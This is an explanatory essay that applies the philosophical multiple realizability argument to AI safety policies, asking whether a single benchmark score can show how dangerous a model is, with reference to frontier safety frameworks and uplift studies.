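# Can dangerous AI outcomes be predicted from a single capability score? The multiple realizability objection and its replies

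## Background: capability thresholds and the argument against type reduction

The multiple realizability objection is an argument against judging how dangerous an AI model is from one measured capability. Its premise is that a given harm can usually come about in more than one way, through different abilities of the model, different attached tools or different users. If that is right, there may be no single capability, let alone a single test score, that rises and falls with the danger in a lawlike way. The form of the argument comes from the philosophy of mind, where Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor used it in the 1960s and 1970s against the view that every kind of mental state is identical with some kind of brain state.

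The question matters to AI companies because their safety policies depend on measured capabilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of these policies describe levels of capability that would pose severe risk, and the companies use test results to judge whether a model has crossed them.

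### From a test score to a judgement about risk

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, and people take a model's score on it as evidence of a capability. A capability is what a model can reliably do when properly prompted and equipped, which may be more than it does on any one test. Deployment risk is the expected harm, over a stated period, from a model as people actually use it. A model has the same capabilities whether ten vetted researchers or a hundred million strangers can use it, but the expected harm differs.

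*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an early programme for testing models for dangerous capabilities. It distinguishes a model's ability to cause extreme harm from its propensity to do so, meaning its tendency to put its abilities to harmful use. Its rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its profile of capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. Because the rule already assumes misuse or harmful propensities, developers only need to measure capabilities to apply it.

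Two years later, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a fuller account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer gets from a score to a decision about misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do harm.

To set a capability threshold, a developer starts with threat modelling. The developer describes who might cause a severe harm, to whom, by what means and through which steps, and then identifies which model abilities would make that harm significantly more likely. The threshold is the level of capability at which access to the model would make an actor much better able to cause severe harm than existing tools do.

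A threshold of this kind is a description in words, so the developer cannot test a model against it directly. Instead, the developer chooses proxy tasks that it believes correlate closely with the abilities the harm would require. These include multiple-choice questions, open questions that a human marks, and tasks the model performs as an agent with software tools. The developer may also have people attempt a difficult task with the model's help and measure how much better they do. It then maps the threshold to "some concrete, measurable score" on these tasks. If the model scores below the mark, the developer infers that it lacks the capability, and therefore cannot contribute much to the harm and needs no special safeguards. Shah and colleagues call this kind of argument an inability case.

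They acknowledge that the method can go wrong. Thresholds tend to be abstract. If the threshold is that a model gives an amateur "meaningful" help with a weapon, someone has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count, and that takes a great deal of threat modelling. Developers also can't test the harm itself, so they can only test related knowledge and hope that it is a good proxy. And because they don't test continuously, they set the cutoff score some distance below the real threshold, to leave time to prepare safeguards before a later model crosses it.

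The score also depends on how hard the testers try. Better prompting, added tools or further training can draw out abilities that a plain test misses. Shah and colleagues cite work in which these techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times. A determined attacker may put in more effort than the developer's team did, and they consider it an open question how much effort is enough.

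Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, a November 2025 model, shows how such thresholds are applied. Google's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for cyber attacks when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. A lower alert threshold serves as an early warning. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges on a benchmark of separate attack skills, where the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Google counted a challenge as solved if a single attempt out of between 10 and 200 succeeded, which is a generous standard but a sensible one for ruling out danger. This result put the model over the alert threshold. However, the model completed none of 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks with several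 stages. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and released it, keeping safeguards in place as a precaution. The two sets of tasks gave conflicting evidence about the same threat, and it took expert judgement to decide which was relevant to the critical level.

The wording of a threshold determines how much evidence is needed for each step, from score to threshold and from threshold to risk. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and defines the critical levels as the "minimal set of capabilities" that a model must have to cause it. For cyber attacks and biological weapons, however, the definitions already include the harm, because a model reaches the level when its help results in additional expected harm at severe scale. The step from threshold to risk is then true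 by definition, and only the step from score to threshold needs empirical evidence. One of the levels for AI research is instead defined by capability alone. A model reaches it when it can do the work of any team at Google that is improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost, so evidence is still needed that harm follows from reaching the level.

Google has also made its alerts less dependent on test scores. The February 2025 version of its framework attached a specific alert threshold to its early warning tests. The 2026 version allows the alert to draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. It also adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels for risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists separate assessments against the two tiers.

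### Four strengths of mapping

Let *s* be a model's score, *c* the cut-off, *R* the deployment risk and *r* the highest risk that the developer or a regulator will accept. The statement that a score indicates danger could mean at least four different things, depending on how tight a link it assumes between score and risk.

| Mapping | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way law | *R* > *r* if and only if *s* ≥ *c* | A dangerous model with a low score, or a safe one with a high score |
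| Rule-in only | If *s* ≥ *c*, then *R* > *r* | A safe model with a high score |
| Rule-out only | If *s* < *c*, then *R* ≤ *r* | A dangerous model with a low score |
| Statistical tendency | *R* is higher on average among models with higher *s* | Evidence across many models that *R* does not rise with *s* |

The two-way law is by far the strongest claim. As a law, it has to hold for models that nobody has built yet as well as for those already tested, and it makes a high score both necessary and sufficient for high risk. Rule-in inference, from a high score to high risk, requires only that a high score be sufficient. Rule-out inference, from a low score to low risk, requires only that a high score be necessary. Either can be sound while the other fails. For example, Google writes that the knowledge covered by its multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry is "necessary, but not sufficient"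 for helping someone to cause harm. If this is right, the tests support rule-out inference but give little support to rule-in inference.

A statistical tendency is a weaker claim than any of these and much harder to refute, because individual exceptions in either direction don't disprove it. A regulator can use it to decide which models to examine first, but it guarantees nothing about a particular model.

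Google relies mainly on rule-out inference. Under the 2026 framework, a model that has reached none of the critical levels counts as an acceptable risk for deployment, because it should lack the capabilities that a severe harm would require. A model over a critical level "may" pose heightened risk, but Google does not conclude from this that the risk is unacceptable. It asks how much risk remains once it has added safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is closer to rule-in inference, although it starts from a whole profile of capabilities and assumes misuse instead of predicting it.

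The word "fixed" adds a condition to any of the four claims. A fixed mapping assigns the same risk level to a score whatever the deployment, the actor or the date, so risk is a function of the score alone, *R* = *f*(*s*). A conditional mapping also depends on how the developer deploys the model (*d*), who uses it (*a*) and the date (*t*), so *R* = *f*(*s*, *d*, *a*, *t*). "Any model below 40 per cent is safe enough" is a fixed rule-out claim. "Any model below 40 per cent is safe enough for the next six months, behind a monitored interface, against attackers of modest means" is a conditional one, and it could be true even if the fixed claim is false.

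When a model is above one of Google's critical levels, the company judges the remaining risk of misuse by considering the scale of the deployment, whether other public models can already do the same things, and how often people have tried to misuse such models. For models below these levels, Google sets no such conditions, so its rule-out claim is meant to hold for any deployment.

Whether a capability sets off an alert also depends on when the model is tested. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better on a gene-cloning benchmark but did not set off the alert, because Google had since recalibrated it to track real-world harm more closely. Shah and colleagues expect such changes because the right thresholds move as society adapts to AI. Shevlane and colleagues gave another reason for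 them: a model might later use, as tools, other models that did not exist when its developer tested it.

### Putnam on pain

The mind–brain identity theory, which Putnam attacked, dates from the 1950s. Its defenders held that a sensation such as pain is a brain process. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this relation to the one between water and H₂O. Whatever is water is H₂O, and vice versa.

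Putnam published his argument in 1967 as "Psychological Predicates" and later reprinted it as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), the title philosophers now use. The paper treats "Is pain a brain state?" as a scientific question, not one about the meanings of words. People can tell that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, even though temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. In the same way, people could know they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains even if pain is a brain state, so their ignorance is not an objection to the identity theory. If the theory is wrong, it is because the facts are unlikely to fit it.

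Putnam then argues that its defenders must find a single physical-chemical state such that any organism is in pain if and only if it has a suitable brain and that brain is in the state. Mammal and reptile brains must be able to be in this state, and so must octopus brains, since Putnam has no doubt that octopuses feel pain. No physically possible creature that is incapable of pain may ever be in it. Natural law must also guarantee that the brain of any extraterrestrial creature that can feel pain will be in the same state when it does.

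Putnam accepted that this was possible. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, into almost the same structure, and evolution might conceivably have produced the same physical correlate of pain in every creature that feels pain. But he thought it "an ambitious hypothesis", and more ambitious still because identity theorists made the same claim about every psychological state. A single exception would refute the theory, such as hunger having one physical correlate in mammals and another in octopuses, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such exception exists.

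The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, that mental kind is not identical with any one of them.
3. Therefore at least some mental kinds are not identical with any one physical kind.

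The argument is valid. Premise 1 is a claim about the world, which the octopus and extraterrestrial examples are meant to support. Premise 2 rests on the logic of identity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* illustrates with two imaginary people. When Alexander is in pain, his c-fibres fire, but when Madeleine is in pain, she has q-fibre firing and no c-fibre firing. If pain were c-fibre firing, anything in pain would necessarily have firing c-fibres, just as anything with a mass of one kilogram necessarily has a mass of 2.2 pounds. Madeleine's case shows that pain is not c-fibre firing, and Alexander's shows that it is not q-fibre firing either.

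Putnam himself proposed that pain is a functional state. On this view, a state counts as pain because of its place in an organisation, meaning which sensory inputs lead to it, which other states it leads to and with what probability, and what behaviour results. He modelled the organisation on a computer's table of instructions, which specifies how states follow one another but not what the machine is made of. The term "realization" comes from this model. A physical system realizes an abstract description when its states are related in the way the description specifies, so different systems can realize the same description, just as different machines can run the same program. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the octopus passage does not contain the word. Putnam claimed there only that pain is unlikely to correspond to exactly one physical state.

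Putnam foresaw that his opponents could try to escape his argument by defining "state A or state B" as a single physical state and identifying pain with it. He wrote that this "does not have to be taken seriously". He did not say why in that passage, but Fodor later gave a reason.

### Actual and possible realizers

Multiple realization occurs when two relevantly different physical kinds actually realize one higher-level kind, whereas multiple realizability requires only that they could. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of each. Humans have memories in virtue of the hippocampus and bees in virtue of quite different structures called mushroom bodies, which looks like actual multiple realization. Silicon implants might one day store human memories too, and that possibility is an example of multiple realizability.

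A possible counterexample is enough for Putnam's argument. If pain is c-fibre firing, pain cannot occur without it, so the mere possibility of Madeleine refutes the identity. Early identity theorists regarded their identities as contingent, meaning that things could have been otherwise, but they also held that these identities follow from natural law. A creature that the laws of nature permit is therefore a counterexample even if it never evolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, metaphysicians came to concentrate on possible cases, while philosophers who took their lead from the brain sciences looked for actual ones.

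The two claims require different evidence. Establishing multiple realization requires at least two real cases that share the higher-level property but differ in relevant ways underneath. Establishing multiple realizability requires only good reason to think that a second realizer could exist. This is easier, but something we can easily imagine may still be contrary to the laws of nature.

### Fodor on bridge laws

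Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from psychology to every science other than basic physics. His target was the doctrine that all such "special" sciences must in the end reduce to physics, and he began by stating exactly what a reduction would involve. Suppose that psychology or economics contains a law to the effect that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂:

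S₁*x* → S₂*x*

To reduce it, a scientist needs a physical law, P₁*x* → P₂*x*, and two statements that connect the vocabularies:

S₁*x* ⇄ P₁*x* and S₂*x* ⇄ P₂*x*

The connecting statements are called bridge laws. Each links a kind in one science with a kind in the other, so that wherever there is an S₁ there is a P₁, and vice versa. Using the bridge laws, the scientist can derive the law of the special science from the law of physics.

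Fodor thought people believed in reduction because they had confused it with token physicalism, a more modest claim that he accepted. A token is a single instance of a type. The string "1 1 2" contains two types of numeral and three tokens, since the type "1" occurs twice. Token physicalism is the claim that every individual event that any science covers is a physical event. On this view, each particular pain is a physical event, and so is each particular purchase. Reduction is a much stronger claim, because it requires a matching type in physics for each *type* in the special science. Token physicalism does not imply this, because all the pains in the world could be physical events without having any interesting physical property in common.

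Fodor used "interesting type" to mean a natural kind, and he held that the natural kinds of a science are, roughly, the ones that appear in its laws. Many true descriptions don't pick out a natural kind. For example, many things have been moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but that doesn't make any law of nature apply to them.

Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, the economists' maxim that bad money drives out good. The maxim is about monetary exchanges, and every monetary exchange is a physical event. Some involve strings of wampum, the shell beads that served as currency in parts of North America, while others involve dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. A physical description covering them all would have to be what Fodor called "wildly disjunctive", a long list of the form "P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ". The bridge law for money would need that list on its physical side, and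 Fodor had two objections to this.

The list of physical forms that a monetary exchange can take is very unlikely to be a natural kind of physics. Physicists have no law that covers shells, banknotes and signatures as a group. What monetary exchanges have in common is economic, and it would be an accident "on a cosmic scale" if that coincided with a single physical kind.

The other is that a bridge law has to be a law, so it must cover every possible system of exchange, including ones nobody has devised. Fodor imagined an immortal scientist who, at the end of history, might compile an accurate list of all the physical forms that money ever took. The list would only record what had happened to exist, so it would not support any conclusion about the next currency. Like Putnam's argument, this one relies on possible realizers, and Fodor used computers to make the point about minds. If machines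 with no neurons could have a psychology like ours, then no law can tie psychological kinds to neurological ones.

A defender of reduction might reply that the list inherits lawfulness from its members. If it is a law that P₁ brings about Q₁, and a law that P₂ brings about Q₂, then whenever P₁ or P₂ occurs, Q₁ or Q₂ occurs. The defender can ask why that is not also a law. Fodor gave the example of two laws, that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates and that friction causes heat. He thought that joining them with "or" produces a true statement, that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat, but not a third law. He admitted that nobody is forced to agree, but anyone who disagrees must give up the idea that the natural kinds of a science are the ones its laws mention, and he did not know what other account of kinds could replace it.

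He thought it very improbable that there is a physical kind for every economic or psychological one, but he did not claim to have proved that reduction is impossible. He wrote that his reasons were not "knock-down" ones, because the world could turn out to be that way.

The argument leaves the special sciences with their own laws and explains why those laws have exceptions. Suppose that S₁ can occur in a dozen physical forms, and that laws of physics connect eleven of them with some form of S₂. When S₁ occurs in the twelfth form, S₂ may not follow, and if it doesn't, the generalisation fails even though no law of physics has been broken. An economist could remove the exceptions by having a separate economics for each physical kind of money, but would then have nothing to say about money in general. Fodor thought that scientists rightly prefer to keep the broad kinds and accept the exceptions.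 Economists can then state laws about money, and physicists can explain the mechanism behind each transaction, but no measurement of weight, metal content or ink will separate the things that could serve as money from the things that could not.

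## The argument restated for AI evaluation

The AI version of the argument puts a severe harm in the place of pain or money, and puts the pathways to that harm in the place of its physical forms. A harm pathway is a set of conditions (capabilities, tools, actors and targets) that together are enough to bring the harm about. A pathway is minimal if it has nothing to spare, so that taking away any one condition would prevent the harm. The argument then runs as follows:

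1. A given severe harm has more than one minimal pathway.
2. No single capability that a benchmark measures belongs to all of these pathways.
3. A fixed mapping from a benchmark score to the risk of the harm holds only if the benchmark measures a capability that belongs to all of them.
4. Therefore no fixed mapping from a benchmark score to the risk of the harm holds.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 is the main reason to believe premise 2 but doesn't establish it, because a harm could have many pathways that all depend on one capability, a shared condition called a bottleneck. Similarly, if all five doors of a house open onto one courtyard, a guard there will see every burglar.

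Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. They could be true of cyber attacks but not of biological weapons, and new tools could make them true next year even if they are false now. Premise 3 is a claim about what a mapping requires, so no experiment can test it. It is true of some kinds of mapping but not others.

The argument assumes that benchmarks measure capabilities accurately, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many do not, partly because models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Better tests might fix that, but even a perfect test of one capability would not measure the others.

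Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form or under this name, so the numbered version is a reconstruction. The nearest precursor is Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI might contribute to extinction or another permanent catastrophe. They reject the simple view that a more capable AI means greater danger. For disasters that an AI system causes on its own, they consider a combination of conditions, including capability, autonomy and access to the outside world. They add that this combination is not "a universal checklist", because people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. They also warn that we can conclude little about overall risk from blocking one pathway until someone has examined the alternatives.

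Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, where they complain that existing methods often include no serious attempt to assess all the pathways to harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a single safety argument, which would be weaker if a model could cause severe harm without the abilities the developer tested for.

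### Many pathways and changing contexts

Critics of benchmarks often run together two objections that have different consequences. Suppose that a harm *H* occurs exactly when a model has capability *A* in circumstances *X*, or capability *B* in circumstances *Y*:

*H* ⇄ (*A* and *X*) or (*B* and *Y*)

If a developer tests only for *A*, the harm can still occur through *B* even when the model scores low. This is the many-pathways objection, and it challenges rule-out inference, from a low score to low risk. The context objection is that one capability has different effects in different settings. It challenges rule-in inference, from a high score to high risk, because the harm may not occur if circumstances *X* are absent.

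A low-scoring model that contributes to a severe harm is evidence for the many-pathways objection, while a high-scoring model that does no harm is evidence for the context objection. A developer can respond to the many-pathways objection by testing for *B* as well as *A*, but more capability tests won't address the context objection because they don't show whether circumstances *X* hold.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that safety arguments often assume that if a model does not show a capability in tests, it probably can't cause harm "using that capability". This assumption may well be true, but the many-pathways objection still applies, because the model could still cause the same harm in some other way. To conclude that the model can't cause the harm at all, a developer also needs to show that every pathway to it uses the capability.

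Safety engineers have long taken the context objection for granted. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts the "upstream" assessment of a general AI model with the "downstream" assessment of a product in the setting where people will use it. Its example is a humanoid robot, which poses different risks in different places. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

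McDermid and his colleagues are sceptical even about assessing simple parts in isolation. A car-industry standard allows engineers to analyse a component apart from its use. In the group's experience, this is harder than analysing a finished design, because the engineers have to consider every way someone might use the component. An electric motor, for instance, might drive one wheel or a whole axle. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

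AI companies' safety policies already differ in how much context they include. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the companies' thresholds for cyber attacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm, so the same capability can meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. The paper proposes translating evidence about capability into expected annual harm under specified release conditions.

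A conditional mapping answers the context objection directly, but it only partly answers the many-pathways objection. Specifying the users and the deployment closes some pathways. For example, a model available only to vetted researchers can't help an anonymous criminal unless it leaks. But pathway *B* may remain open in that setting, and a test for *A* will still miss it.

### Is safety a property of a model?

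The best-known version of the context objection comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their paper *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, looking at a model alone cannot answer questions about AI safety. Such questions make sense only in a specified context.

The argument's main example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be ordinary, such as a reminder about a deadline. The danger comes from the linked web page or attached file, which the model that wrote the email had no access to. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

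Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask a model are about general biology, so the only way to guarantee that the model wouldn't help is to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist can have a model write accurate summaries of news stories, then add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had 50 times the effect of false content.

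The essay is mainly about misuse, and they expect the argument to apply less strongly to accidents and other failures. Even within misuse, they allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They first listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the image has consented. The correction clarifies their criterion, which is that safety is a property of the model only when the harm doesn't depend on facts outside the model's output.

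Cullen O'Keefe replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He accepts a number of their points but objects to the blanket statement. His title means that intervening on the model itself sometimes makes sense. Other measures belong in the surrounding system or the deployment, and deciding which measure should go where takes skill.

This claim is weaker than the one Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Better brakes make a car safer, although nobody can work out the risk of a journey from the brakes alone. Similarly, training a model to refuse some requests may reduce harm even if nobody could tell how much harm remains by inspecting the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want developers to train models to refuse requests for abuse material. O'Keefe is right that their slogan doesn't imply that developers should leave models unchanged, but his reply doesn't show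 that anyone can predict risk from a model's score.

The slogan does not refute rule-out inference either. If a model is too weak to help with any step of a harm, it is safe in every context, and a developer can find this out by testing the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) overlooks this when it dismisses claims about the safety of components, made without a context of use, as "merely technical artifice". The same paper defines a safety claim as one that covers all foreseen states of a system and its environment. A sound argument that a model cannot contribute to a harm would meet that definition.

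To undermine rule-out inference, a critic has to show that weak models can also contribute to harm. The phishing example partly shows this, because writing a plausible email takes much less ability than breaking into a computer. A company that tested only for advanced hacking skills would miss the phishing risk. However, the part of the argument that relies on missing context is weaker for models that work as agents, which may handle the web page and the attachment as well as the email.

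### Sufficient without being necessary

The philosopher Robert Richardson argued in *Functionalism and Reductionism* (1979) that multiple realizability is a weaker objection to reduction than Fodor supposed, and his reply carries over to AI. Fodor required bridge laws to run in both directions, a requirement he took from the standard account of reduction, which Ernest Nagel published in 1961. Richardson argued that Fodor and Putnam were wrong to see a conflict between Nagel's account and multiple realization.

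According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the reply, Nagel's historical examples all use two-way connections, but the principle behind them needs only one-way connections, which state physical conditions sufficient for the higher-level kind. Richardson cited passages where Nagel seems to have recognised this, but the reading is contested. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* gives the textbook version of Nagel's account, in which the concepts of the two theories must apply to exactly the same things.

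Richardson's logical point holds whoever is right about Nagel. If c-fibre firing and q-fibre firing both produce pain, neither is necessary for pain, but each can still be sufficient. The multiple realizability objection therefore still applies to the identity theory, because an identity has to hold in both directions, but not to generalisations that go only from the physical condition to the mental one.

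Finding a second pathway to a harm therefore never refutes a rule-in claim. If every model that scores above 80 per cent is dangerous, that remains true even if some models that score 20 per cent are dangerous too. A statistical tendency can also survive such a finding. Premise 3 of the AI argument is thus too strong. It is true of two-way laws and rule-out claims, which both make a high score necessary for high risk, but false of rule-in claims and statistical tendencies. The premises support only the narrower conclusion that **no fixed two-way law and no fixed rule-out rule holds**. That is still a serious matter for companies such as Google, which rely mainly on rule-out inference.

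Richardson's reply also helps rule-in inference less than it first seems to. The identity theorist holds that c-fibre firing is enough for pain by itself, but a capability is only one part of a pathway to harm, which also includes tools, actors and targets. The sufficient condition in the formula above is *A* together with *X*, and a benchmark measures only *A*. So the many-pathways objection does not defeat a fixed rule-in claim, but the context objection still applies.

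Richardson dealt with a similar complication in the philosophy of mind. He discussed both "plurality of physical realization" and plurality of function, where one physical kind serves different functions, and held that neither conflicts with Nagel's account. For AI, one can handle the complication by including the circumstances in the sufficient condition. Shevlane and colleagues do something like this in their rule of thumb by assuming misuse or harmful propensities from the start.

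### Causes and constituents

The analogy with the philosophy of mind has a weak point. If c-fibre firing realizes pain, the two occur at the same time, whereas a model's capability may appear months before the harm it contributes to.

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, distinguishes realization from causation in general terms. When a lower-level property realizes a higher-level one, a system has both at the same time, and has the higher-level one solely in virtue of the lower-level one. If causes come before their effects, realization can't be a kind of causation. Fodor had made the related observation that bridge laws, unlike causation, run in both directions.

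Harm pathways are causal. A model, an attacker and a poorly defended power station cause a blackout, but they do not constitute it in the way that neurons may constitute a pain. In Fodor's scheme, the link between a capability and a harm is more like the law that S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations than the bridge law between S₁ and P₁.

One can try to repair the analogy by replacing the harm with the risk of harm. An undamaged glass is already fragile because of its present structure. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. A deployed AI system might likewise have a certain level of risk before anything goes wrong, because of its current model, tools, safeguards and users. Different combinations of these could give the same level of risk, which would be multiple realization in the proper sense.

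The repair has a drawback, because the obvious way to define a disposition, by a conditional, faces counterexamples. Under such a definition, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample that derives from the philosopher David Lewis. Suppose that a man who hates polystyrene destroys any polystyrene cup that someone strikes. The cup would then break when struck, even though it is not fragile.

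An email-writing model is in a similar position if an attacker is ready to add a malicious link. Harm would follow if the model wrote the email, yet the model may be no more dangerous than a word processor. If we count the attacker as part of the system, the system is dangerous. There is therefore no fact about the system's disposition until someone decides where the system ends, and *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that the boundary between a system and its environment is often hard to define firmly. Deployment risk concerns a model as people actually use it, so the system must include at least its users, even the malicious ones.

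Treating risk as a disposition also makes it harder to apply findings about one system to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Colin Klein argues that materials scientists have discovered a great deal about brittle steel, but little of it applies to brittle glass. If risk is like brittleness, a careful study of amateurs who misuse chatbots may reveal little about autonomous agents, even if the two are equally risky.

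The many-pathways objection does not need this repair, because it requires only that one effect have several alternative causes. Sober considers the possibility that cigarette smoke contains several carcinogens and that different brands contain different ones. He uses the case to defend explanations at the level of molecules, but it also illustrates the objection. A test for one carcinogen could not show that a cigarette was safe, even though smoke plainly causes cancer.

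The causal version does require more evidence. A merely possible counterexample refutes an identity, so Putnam could appeal to imaginary extraterrestrials. A rule-out claim, however, states only that the risk stays below an acceptable level, so a critic of capability thresholds has to find pathways likely enough to push the risk above that level. Defenders can also close a causal pathway after they discover it, for example by repairing the software that an attacker would exploit.

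### When two pathways count as two

Premise 1 would be trivial if every difference counted as a new pathway. Two criminals who do the same thing from different cities haven't found two ways of doing it. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro faced the same problem with minds. In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), an article for the Blog of the APA, they write that anyone who appeals to multiple realization must explain what makes the realizers the same and what makes them different.

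Their own account has four conditions. According to Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if:

1. one system of classification puts As and Bs in the same kind;
2. another system puts them in different kinds;
3. the features that separate them in the second system are among those that unite them in the first;
4. the difference between them is more than the ordinary variation found within a single kind.

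They sum this up by saying the realizers must be "differently the same", and they usually illustrate it with corkscrews. A red and a blue corkscrew fail the third condition, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. Two corkscrews with handles of slightly different lengths fail the fourth, because the length matters but the difference is only one of degree. A waiter's corkscrew, which has a single hinged lever, and a double-lever corkscrew meet all four conditions, because they remove corks by different mechanisms.

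For harm pathways, the first system classifies by the harm and the second by the abilities the model must supply. Pathways that differ only in the criminal's city fail the third condition, and those that differ only slightly in the amateur's skill fail the fourth. But suppose one model guides an amateur through a task the amateur doesn't understand, and another does a month's routine work in a day for an expert who needs no guidance. The harm may be identical, but the first pathway depends on the model's knowledge and ability to explain, and the second on its ability to work alone for long periods. They therefore count as two pathways by Polger and Shapiro's standard. They might still share some further capability, so the case supports premise 1 without establishing premise 2.

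Polger and Shapiro think that genuine multiple realization of mental states is rarer than philosophers have assumed, and one of their examples suggests a test for AI. Experimenters rerouted the visual nerves of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but not as well as normal ferrets, so Polger and Shapiro deny that the two brain regions performed the same function. By the same standard, an alternative pathway that leads to a much smaller harm is not a second pathway to the original harm. To show that a threshold for catastrophic attacks misses a pathway, a critic has to find another one that leads to catastrophe.

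The argument also depends on how finely harms and capabilities are described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale complain that defenders of multiple realization describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes a mismatch almost inevitable. A critic of AI thresholds could create the same mismatch by grouping all "serious cyber attacks" together while dividing hacking into fifty skills. A defender of thresholds could instead define a capability so broadly, for example as "problem-solving", that every pathway includes it. A fair evaluation takes both descriptions from the rule being examined, using the harm as the safety policy defines it and the capability as the benchmark measures it.

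Shapiro also poses a dilemma. If two realizers work in the same way, they are not really different. If they work in very different ways, they have so little in common that any laws covering both will be "numbingly dull", and scientists would do better to split the kind in two. This objection is stronger against a science than against a safety policy, because a regulator groups attacks by the damage they do and has reason to prevent all of them even if no interesting law covers them. Still, a developer could split the harm by threat model and look for a separate mapping in each case, much as the philosopher Jaegwon Kim proposed separate "local reductions" for different kinds of creature.

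Other philosophers doubt that the four conditions make multiple realization rare. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* accepts the conditions as a useful contribution but argues that more cases in biology meet them than Polger and Shapiro suggest. Levin (2016), in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, finds the conditions plausible but sometimes hard to apply, because philosophers can dispute which similarities are relevant.

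The kind of case most relevant to AI comes from Ken Aizawa, a defender of multiple realization discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Several properties often produce a result jointly, and a change in one can compensate for a change in another. Aizawa calls these compensatory differences. They can leave the result exactly the same, so they avoid the objection to the ferret example. Better tools or a more skilled user might likewise compensate for a model's lower capability. If so, a cut-off based only on the model's score will be too high for some users and too low for others.

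## Evidence that one harm can be reached in different ways

Researchers can't test the argument's premises on real catastrophes, so they use harmless stand-ins, such as growing cells in a laboratory or breaking into a simulated company network, and count how often people or models succeed. The first premise, that a severe harm has more than one minimal pathway, needs evidence that strength in one factor, such as the model, the tools or the user's skill, can make up for weakness in another. Evidence that improving each factor raises the chance of success isn't enough, because success might still require all of them.

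### Users with different levels of skill

Unskilled people should gain the most from a model that can replace a user's skill, while experts should gain the most from one that takes skill to use well. Studies so far support both predictions, depending on the task.

AI models can replace a good deal of biological expertise in work done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices questions and computing tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten of them, from fields such as philosophy and English, alternated between using several AI models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked under only one condition. AI access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised average accuracy from about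 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it. Experts with the internet but no AI scored 22.2 per cent, although they had at most half an hour for each question.

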